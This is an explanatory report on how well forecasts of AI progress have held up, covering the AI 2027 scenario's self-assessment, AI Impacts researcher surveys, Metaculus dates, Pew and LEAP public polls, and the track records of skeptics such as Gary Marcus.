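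The choice of baseline had an even larger effect on the result for the time horizon. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the group's original graph, and at 104% when measured against a typical run of the underlying model. The original graph contained an error, but most readers of the scenario had seen only that graph.

One measure's low score of 17% reflects a revised estimate more than slow progress. The group had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this overestimate is the main reason for the low score. Because the starting point was wrong, the score is weak evidence of how fast the speed-up was growing.

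Predictions in words are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. The AI Futures Project judged most of its own to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that personal assistants would struggle to win users. It admitted that some described things already true in April 2025, and one commenter complained that "frequently updated" models could mean almost anything. The group also recorded a clear miss. The scenario gives the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the group put the real lead at two months at most. The self-assessment was not flattering overall, and the group published its predictions and resolutions in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check the grading.

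The accuracy of the AI 2027 scenario is an imperfect measure of its forecasters' accuracy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### The forecasts of November 2026

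In April 2026 the group moved these dates again, making them earlier, and reported that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous few months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes to the forecasts. The forecasters were no longer satisfied with relying on the time horizon, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automating a programmer's job, so they also began to use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

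Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

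The reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives a speedup from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.6 times. At the low end, progress could well be behind the scenario again. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

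In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters overreacted to one report after paying too little attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

In an earlier pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Both groups thought such an acceleration unlikely, with a median of 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. A near-doubling at one company is still well short of a threefold acceleration lasting two years, so both forecasts remain open.

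## When researchers and forecasting platforms expect human-level AI

The forecasters who expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 are far from typical of the field. In a December 2024 survey of 1,580 published AI researchers, the combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The survey report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It is the fourth in a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions each time, so the series shows how researchers' expectations have changed.

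The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. A single remaining task that people do better or more cheaply is enough to fail this standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, used a less strict standard, asking some of the same researchers about "almost all" economically relevant tasks.

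| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also widened its pool in 2023, from authors at two machine learning conferences to those at six publication venues, so some of that drop may reflect who was asked.

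A 10% response rate is about normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisers paid respondents about $50 each, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may still overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

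The known gaps in the sample may instead make the combined date too late. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI earlier than others did, but were less likely to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. If they expect faster progress than academics do, their absence also makes the date too late. The 2042 figure was also 21 months old when it was published, and researchers had answered before most of the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026 came out.

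### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result can therefore be 2042 even if no researcher gave that year.

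How the question is asked changes the answers a great deal. Half the respondents name a year for a given probability, and the other half give a probability for a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the unprocessed answers from 2023.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | 20 years |
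| How likely is this within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is this within 40 years? | 50% |
| How many years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | 70 years |
| How likely is this within 50 years? | 10% |

The first three rows concern the same milestone, but the estimated time until a 50% chance of reaching it is 20 years in one version of the question and 40 in the other. Individuals also disagreed widely. Among those asked for a number of years, the 15th percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th was 50.

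Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. The forecast dates for the two are 56 years apart in the latest survey, and were more than a century apart in 2022. They should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or very nearly.

According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the difference is so large. The questions differ in two other ways. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which should make its date somewhat earlier. Respondents also made forecasts for several particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about all occupations. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task".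 This seems the more promising explanation, since the first could account for so large a difference only if respondents thought a major disruption to science was quite likely.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander suggests instead that most respondents had no settled opinion. Many build vision programs or robot arms and may never have considered the question in those terms, so they came up with an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording could change it a lot.

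Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to both questions. With his method, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has good reason to want a single result, since readers otherwise pick one of the two. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the 2023 paper, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described leaving out the occupations question as a bias in her headline figure.

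2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and there is no reason to believe the truth lies between them. The gap also makes the researchers' forecasts hard to prove wrong. If HLMI arrives in 2045, their answer to one question will have been almost exactly right, and their answer to the other about half a century too late.

### The milestones that had already happened

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and many of those forecasts can be checked. Alexander compared the median forecast dates for 32 of the tasks with what AI systems had done by June 2023. Some of his results follow.

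| Milestone | Date expected in 2016 | Date expected in 2022 | When AI first did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
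| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too late and six too early, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The count is a little unfair to them, because in 2023 a milestone expected in 2026 could already count as early but not yet as late. A cleaner test uses only the 11 milestones they had expected by 2023. AI systems had achieved five of these, close to the half that should be met if each date has a 50% chance of being right.

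The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had happened by June 2023, all earlier than expected, and researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. AI systems were writing simple Python code by 2021, but the forecast for this was 2025.

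Grace's team kept these milestones, which had already been met, so that the two surveys would match. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and concluded that the question meant something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed.

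Alexander suspects that the researchers judged how hard a task sounded and picked a number of years to match. Someone who thinks a task sounds "difficult, but not hopeless" might say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. If AI can first do the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks much better than the 2022 one, even though the same habit produced both.

In the 2016 survey, researchers' median forecasts put 15 of the 32 milestones exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved about three years later, whereas it would have moved six if the milestone had stayed the same distance away. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. They had expected Angry Birds to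 come first.

Still, some of the large revisions by the researchers surveyed in 2022 now look justified. They moved the Putnam forecast 24 years earlier, from 2051, and the forecast for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals from 2066 to 2037. Since then, AI systems have reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and found new proofs that may deserve publication. Neither result settles whether AI has reached those two milestones, but both make 2051 and 2066 look far too late. The 2016 survey's good reputation therefore depends partly on Alexander having checked it in 2023, when it was too early to judge its longest forecasts.

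The 2016 group erred in both directions. Their forecasts were too late for programming and probably mathematics, but too early for laundry and several video games. Angry Birds may have remained unbeaten partly because few people with large computers cared about beating it. The evidence of systematic underestimation is much stronger for 2022, although the nine milestones mostly concern language and code, and a single product met five of them. As with the MATH and MMLU forecasts, the nine errors are therefore closer to one big surprise than to nine separate ones.

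*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of reaching each of three milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and creating a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's new one. By May 2026, METR estimated that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. The two programming milestones were therefore probably within reach well before 2028, though a shop would need a payments site to be more reliable than that.

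### Metaculus's two dates

Metaculus users can update their forecasts at any time, so their dates show changes of opinion that occasional surveys miss. Two questions have attracted thousands of forecasts. The easier one is about when the first "weakly general AI" will exist, which, as Alexander outlines it, must pass the SAT (the American college entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one is about the first "general AI system", which must give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. For both, the AI must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell it from a person.

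| When | Median date for weakly general AI | AI results around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | 0% on the first ARC test that year |
| After GPT-3, 2020 | 2033 | The same year |
| 2021 | About 15 years later again | 6.9% on MATH |
| Spring 2022 | Late 2020s or early 2030s | 50.3% on MATH in June |
| Mid-2023 | Little changed | 69.6% on MATH, 86.4% on MMLU |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July |
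| July 2026 | August 2028 | 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.5% in March |

The early swings are hard to defend. Forecasters cut about 20 years from the date after GPT-3, added 15 back for no reason that Alexander could find, and then cut even more in April and May 2022. During those two months, Google published PaLM, the language model behind Minerva, and DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some users attributed the drop to PaLM, which they said had confirmed that more computation would keep producing better models. Others thought the crowd was belatedly admitting something already obvious. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised nearly everyone else but barely moved the date.

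The crowd changed its forecast before Minerva's result on MATH, but if its mid-2023 forecast was about right, its forecast from three years earlier was off by about 25 years.

Most recently, the median date moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI systems improved on nearly every test. Most of this shift may reflect the passage of time rather than a loss of confidence in AI. In August 2025, the date was 20 months away. Suppose forecasters thought the question was equally likely to be settled in each month it remained open, with an even chance of being settled within 20 months. If it stayed open for 11 months and nobody changed their mind, the date would still be 20 months away, so it would have moved 11 months later, leaving five months to explain.

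The resolution criteria are the most likely source of this. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath don't count toward resolving the question, because it requires neither test. A single system has to meet all the requirements, and somebody has to arrange the tests and the judges. A company that sells coding tools has little reason to do this. As early as 2022, one of the site's top 100 forecasters said the main worry was whether any AI "will do all these tests", not whether one could.

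At the time, Alexander saw little sign that the specific requirements mattered. The dates for the two questions had moved more or less together, which suggested to him that forecasters were responding to AI progress in general. That makes sense when the date is 20 years away and a year's delay in organising a test matters little, but the same delay is half of a two-year forecast. In July 2026, the forecast for the harder question was October 2032. Its Lego task requires progress in robotics as well as language models.

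### What a moving date can show

None of these dates for human-level AI can be scored yet, because neither Metaculus question has resolved and HLMI has not arrived on any common reading of its definition. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 yes-or-no Metaculus questions about AI, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on how often things had happened before. Their advantage was about 30% smaller than on the site's questions overall. But accuracy on questions like whether a company will release a product by April is weak evidence of accuracy about a date in the 2030s.

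The changes in researchers' dates are weak evidence that they have been underestimating progress, judging by their later forecasts. Forecasters who already use everything they know should move their dates later about as often as earlier when they get new evidence. The researchers' date for HLMI has moved earlier in all three repeat surveys, even though the passage of time alone tends to push such dates later. However, three moves in the same direction are not rare, and the date for occupations moved 26 years later in 2022.

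The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37, then 24, then 18. Whatever explains their milestone forecasts, researchers were not simply repeating the same comfortable wait for HLMI, as in the old joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away.

Comparing dates from different groups is less useful. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI in spring 2026, later than the surveyed researchers' 2042 for HLMI, even though the panel's definition left out physical work and so should be easier to meet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists. Their definition required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. More than half of those polled said reaching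 AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived would also disagree about which forecasts of it were right.

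## What the general public expects of AI

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys predicted when AI would be able to do particular tasks, so some of their answers can be checked. National opinion polls mostly measure how people feel about AI. None of the polls in this section had respondents predict a benchmark score, so there is no direct record of whether the public expected the scores that AI systems reached. The indirect evidence comes from changes in public mood around the time of the results and from a few studies in which lay people made forecasts.

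The Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, has asked adults six times since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The 2021 result is only roughly comparable with the others because that year's question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining what they do. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

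| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Best AI results since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | About 7% on MATH at the time |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 50.3% on MATH |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 69.6% on MATH, 86.4% on MMLU |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 90% on MATH, silver-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 75.7% on the first ARC test, up from 5% |
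| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Gold-level score at the Olympiad, 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 3% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and by a net one point over the rest of the series. If the earlier surveys were about as precise as the latest, a change of less than 2.5 points between two of them could easily be due to chance. By that standard, the national figure shows no clear change since August 2023.

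### ChatGPT's release and the jump in concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew's second survey began 12 days later. Concern was almost the same as a year earlier, and excitement was slightly lower. Concern jumped some time in the next eight months, as ChatGPT became famous and OpenAI released GPT-4. Only 18% of adults reported using ChatGPT in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so most people knew of it only from the news or other people.

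GPT-4 was a well-known product and also set that year's records on MATH and MMLU, so the jump in concern could have been a reaction to either. Other years separate the two better. Google's Minerva made its large gain on MATH in June 2022 but never became a public product, and concern barely changed that year. Concern also barely changed in the three years after August 2023, despite much larger gains on much harder tests. The timing suggests that the public responded to a famous product and the news about it, with no sign that it responded to test scores.

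Concern is only a rough measure of what people expect of AI, though. Someone may expect more of AI every year without becoming more worried, and a person who already answers "more concerned" can't report a further increase. Expectations could therefore have risen among people who had already decided whether to worry, even though reported concern has been flat since 2023.

The total has also stayed flat since 2023 because large, opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans cancel out. From 2021 to 2023, concern rose 15 points among Democrats and 14 points among Republicans, which is consistent with both reacting to the same events. Since then it has risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account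 for most of the change, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed their views. Both parties' supporters had access to the same benchmark results, so party politics is a more likely cause of the split than AI's measured progress.

The same split appears in Pew's question about whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, the closest thing Pew has to a forecast. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among Democrats it rose 17 points, to 75%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 68%. These predictions about AI's impact are weak evidence of what people think AI can do, since employers might cut jobs in the mistaken belief that AI can do the work.

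Concern about AI has kept rising among adults under 30, reaching 55%, whereas among people aged 30 and over it rose mainly in the first two years after 2021 (Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)). Young adults also use AI more than older people do, so their views may partly reflect experience with improving systems, although they have also grown more worried about job losses, with 73% now expecting fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

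AI is not a top concern for most people. When Gallup asked Americans at the end of 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 0.6% said technology. AI Digest's respondents had expected 2%. Half of Americans say they are concerned when a question mentions AI and offers "more concerned" as an answer, but Gallup has people think of a problem themselves.

The polls also don't support Louis Rosenberg's premise that the public thinks AI is stalling. In February 2026, 63% of the 5,119 adults in a Pew survey said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. A public convinced that AI had stalled would probably have answered differently, although someone could find even slow progress too quick.

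### GPT-5 left no visible trace

Pew's surveys show no clear change in public attitudes toward AI after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, though the model disappointed many people who had hoped for a leap as large as GPT-4's. That disappointment should have lowered expectations if the public judges AI by its products. Concern was at 50% two months before the launch and 52% ten months after it, while excitement went from 10% to 9%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

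This is a weak test, because a few weeks of disappointment could have begun and ended between the two surveys. It is also unclear how a disappointed person would answer, since someone who concludes that AI is less powerful than advertised has less reason to be either excited or concerned.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, includes a sample of the general public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

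Lay participants' expectations did not fall after GPT-5, and they hardly rose during nine months in which the best score on ARC-AGI-2 went from a few per cent to 84.6%. The superforecasters' rating rose more than five times as much. The two professional groups seem to have thought the results relevant to impact, the subject of the question, although it is possible to be impressed by a test result without expecting it to change society.

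GPT-5's reception was a poor guide to measured progress. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was above the faster of the two trends METR had identified, so people who lowered their expectations because the launch felt flat did so against this evidence.

### Early dates for sentient and human-like AI

Some polls ask the public when it expects advanced AI, and the answers are far earlier than most researchers'. The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit, began its survey on AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) in 2021 with 1,232 adults. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that, across the institute's surveys, the US public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence to emerge within two to five years. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 put human-level AI 18 years away.

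The early dates in the AIMS survey are weaker evidence of what people expect AI to be able to do than they seem, because respondents guessed when robots or AIs would become sentient. Sentience usually means the capacity to feel, which no benchmark measures. In the survey of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, 17% said that sentient AI already exists, 45% said it does not and 38% were not sure. This split suggests that respondents had different ideas of what would count as sentience.

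"General intelligence" is closer to a capability, but whether a prediction about it is right also depends on the definition. Someone who said in late 2024 that it was two years away would be right by the definition of the 22.3% of researchers in the Cybernews poll who think AGI has arrived, but wrong by AI Impacts' standard, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

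AIMS respondents' views on policy suggest that they take the prospect of sentient AI seriously. Support for banning its development was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The rise looks steadier than the one-off jump in Pew's series, but samples of about a thousand people are too small for a close comparison.

In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also gave the survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Of these participants, 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. Only 11% of the Prolific participants thought that sentient AI already exists. More contact with AI may make people less likely to believe it is sentient, but the Prolific sample was also better educated and less religious, so contact may not be the reason.

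The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On the survey's main measures, differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. Weighting a sample of volunteers to match the census therefore does not guarantee that they will answer as the public would. This matters for LEAP because its lay group of about 1,400 consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, whom the institute weights to resemble the US population.

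The LEAP group seems unusually positive about AI. In spring 2026, 42% of its members expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the US over 20 years. In Pew's February survey, 16% expected a positive effect on society over the same period. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since 31% of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative" and 13% were not sure.

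### Lay forecasts beside expert forecasts

Even this engaged group expected less of AI than the experts did when the questions were specific. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower figure clearly meant more progress. The public expected less progress on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no significant difference on 9%. The forecasts come from only 14 questions, each with several dates or points on a probability range, so they amount to far fewer than 68 independent comparisons.

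| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath's easier tiers by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of the group expecting at least 90% on that test by 2030 | 23% | 6% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
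| Chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that AI will be at least as important as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

(The last two rows are averages. The second is a share of participants, and the others are medians.)

These gaps look wide, but the groups overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues measure this with a statistic called Cliff's δ, which compares every expert with every lay participant:

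δ = share of pairs in which the expert expects more progress − share of pairs in which the lay participant does

Whether someone is an expert only weakly predicts whether they expect fast progress. Over all the comparable forecasts, δ is 0.16. Ignoring ties, the expert expects more progress in 58% of pairs and the lay participant in 42%. On work hours, one of the widest gaps, δ is 0.29, so the lay participant still gives the higher figure in about 35% of pairs.

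Some of the public's lower forecasts could still prove more accurate than the experts'. On driverless cars, the superforecasters' median was 8%, below the public's 12%, and nobody will know until 2030 which group was closest. FrontierMath is the only row that events have more or less settled. The best score on its easier tiers was 29% in August 2025, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2030 was 50%. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder Tier 4, AI has almost certainly passed both groups' figures already, so both underestimated the pace, the public by more.

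The public's forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success also imply slow progress. The lay group's median forecasts were 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037. That increase is about 1.4 doublings, which would take about six months if the horizon doubled every four months, rather than the more than ten years between the two forecasts. The medians may come from different people, but the group as a whole expected progress to nearly stop.

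An older comparison, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is good evidence that lay people forecast less accurately than the tournament's participants, but it is no evidence that they underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the gap between the 50th percentile and about the 3rd. That score covers all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and doesn't show whether people expected too much or too little. On many of those questions, forecasters scored well by predicting little change, so a lay participant who expected dramatic news on every subject would have scored badly overall but might have done well on AI.

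### How people can expect both more and less than experts

The public in AIMS expects superintelligence within about five years, while the public in LEAP expects AI to need until 2037 to do eight-hour programming tasks reliably. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, but they come from different samples, so there may be nobody who holds both. Still, there is a hint of the same contradiction within LEAP. The average lay participant expected 26% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario, the fastest one offered, while experts expected 23%.

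This hint is weaker than it seems, because a participant with no idea would probably give each of the three scenarios about 33%. If the lay group contained more such people, their answers would pull its average for "rapid" up towards 33% even if nobody in it expected rapid progress. Such guessing may also explain one of the few questions on which the public expected more than the experts. The public's median for AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2027 was 2.5%, compared with the experts' 1.6%, and a careless guess at a number so close to zero has little room to be too low. The public expected this share to grow sixfold by 2040, while the experts expected it to grow nearly sixteenfold.

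Vague terms probably explain most of the early dates in AIMS. A respondent can say that sentient AI is three years away without picturing any task it would do, and so without noticing that the answer implies very high test scores. A question about what share of certain mathematics problems AI will solve is much less open to interpretation. Specific questions also tend to include a current value, which people may adjust too little, whereas the AIMS question includes none. For example, LEAP participants read that generative AI assisted with 2% of work hours, so a forecast of 10% must have felt bold. (A later version of the study behind that figure put the true share at about 4%.)

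Few people have used the strongest systems. In late 2024, 48% of the representative AIMS sample reported none of the listed experiences with AI or robots, such as talking to one. The Pew Research Center found that by February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 24% did so daily. Most used ChatGPT, and only 6% used any version of Anthropic's Claude. That month, METR estimated that the latest Claude model had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, but these summaries give little idea of what a leading model can do with a long task. Some of the most impressive results, such as the gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad, came from systems that the public could not try.

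Lack of contact with AI explains why people know little about it better than it explains their pessimism, since someone who has never used a chatbot could as easily overrate it. People with little contact may take their general picture of AI from films and headlines, but base their specific forecasts on the weak systems they have used. No study here tests this directly. Pew's surveys offer mild evidence against the idea that contact changes attitudes, because reported use of ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026 while overall concern stayed the same.

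Opinion polls don't reward respondents for accuracy, and the resulting carelessness may well contribute to the scatter of dates in AIMS. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low forecasts in LEAP. If it did, lay participants who had forecast accurately in other studies should have expected more progress than those who had not. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups and found no systematic difference.

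## The records of named skeptics, and their bets

People who comment on AI for a living have more reason than poll respondents to be careful, because readers can look up what they wrote. Four well-known skeptics have made enough public statements to check: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the writer Ed Zitron. Of the four, only Brooks attached dates to nearly all his predictions.

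### Marcus's test questions

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong (The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*). After GPT-3 came out that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis prepared 157 more tests. OpenAI refused them access, so an acquaintance ran the tests. In one, someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death.

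GPT-3 passed 71 of the tests, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis warned that this tally means little, because they had chosen hard questions and dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 had answered sensibly. Their magazine article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) was less cautious, with a subtitle saying that the system "has no idea what it's talking about".

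*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 15 of Marcus's questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. The test left out some of his questions, and the ones it used had been public for some time, so they could have been in GPT-4's training data.

In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander describes a cycle that he expected to continue. A skeptic, usually Gary Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a new model fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the skeptic finds slightly harder ones. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus admitted to having a "shtick", but in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed to him the claim that the failures *prove* statistical AI to be a dead end.

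Marcus and Alexander disagreed less than it seemed. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning about objects, time and causes in a day with GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. He claimed only that the next model would fix most of the specific mistakes people had found in the last one, and he doubted that Marcus would deny this. Both expectations came true. A list of failures is therefore good evidence only about the model tested, not its successor.

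### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes predictions for the coming year and grades them himself. He made seven for 2024, including that companies would release several models about as good as GPT-4 but no GPT-5, that prices would fall, and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts). In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3.

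The asterisk understates the progress made that year. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, where GPT-4o had scored 5%, and had raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Anyone who took "no GPT-5" to mean "no big advance" would have been wrong. Still, Marcus had specifically predicted that GPT-5 would not arrive that year, when many enthusiasts expected it, and he was right. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, but it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion.

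Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but did not say which one had failed.

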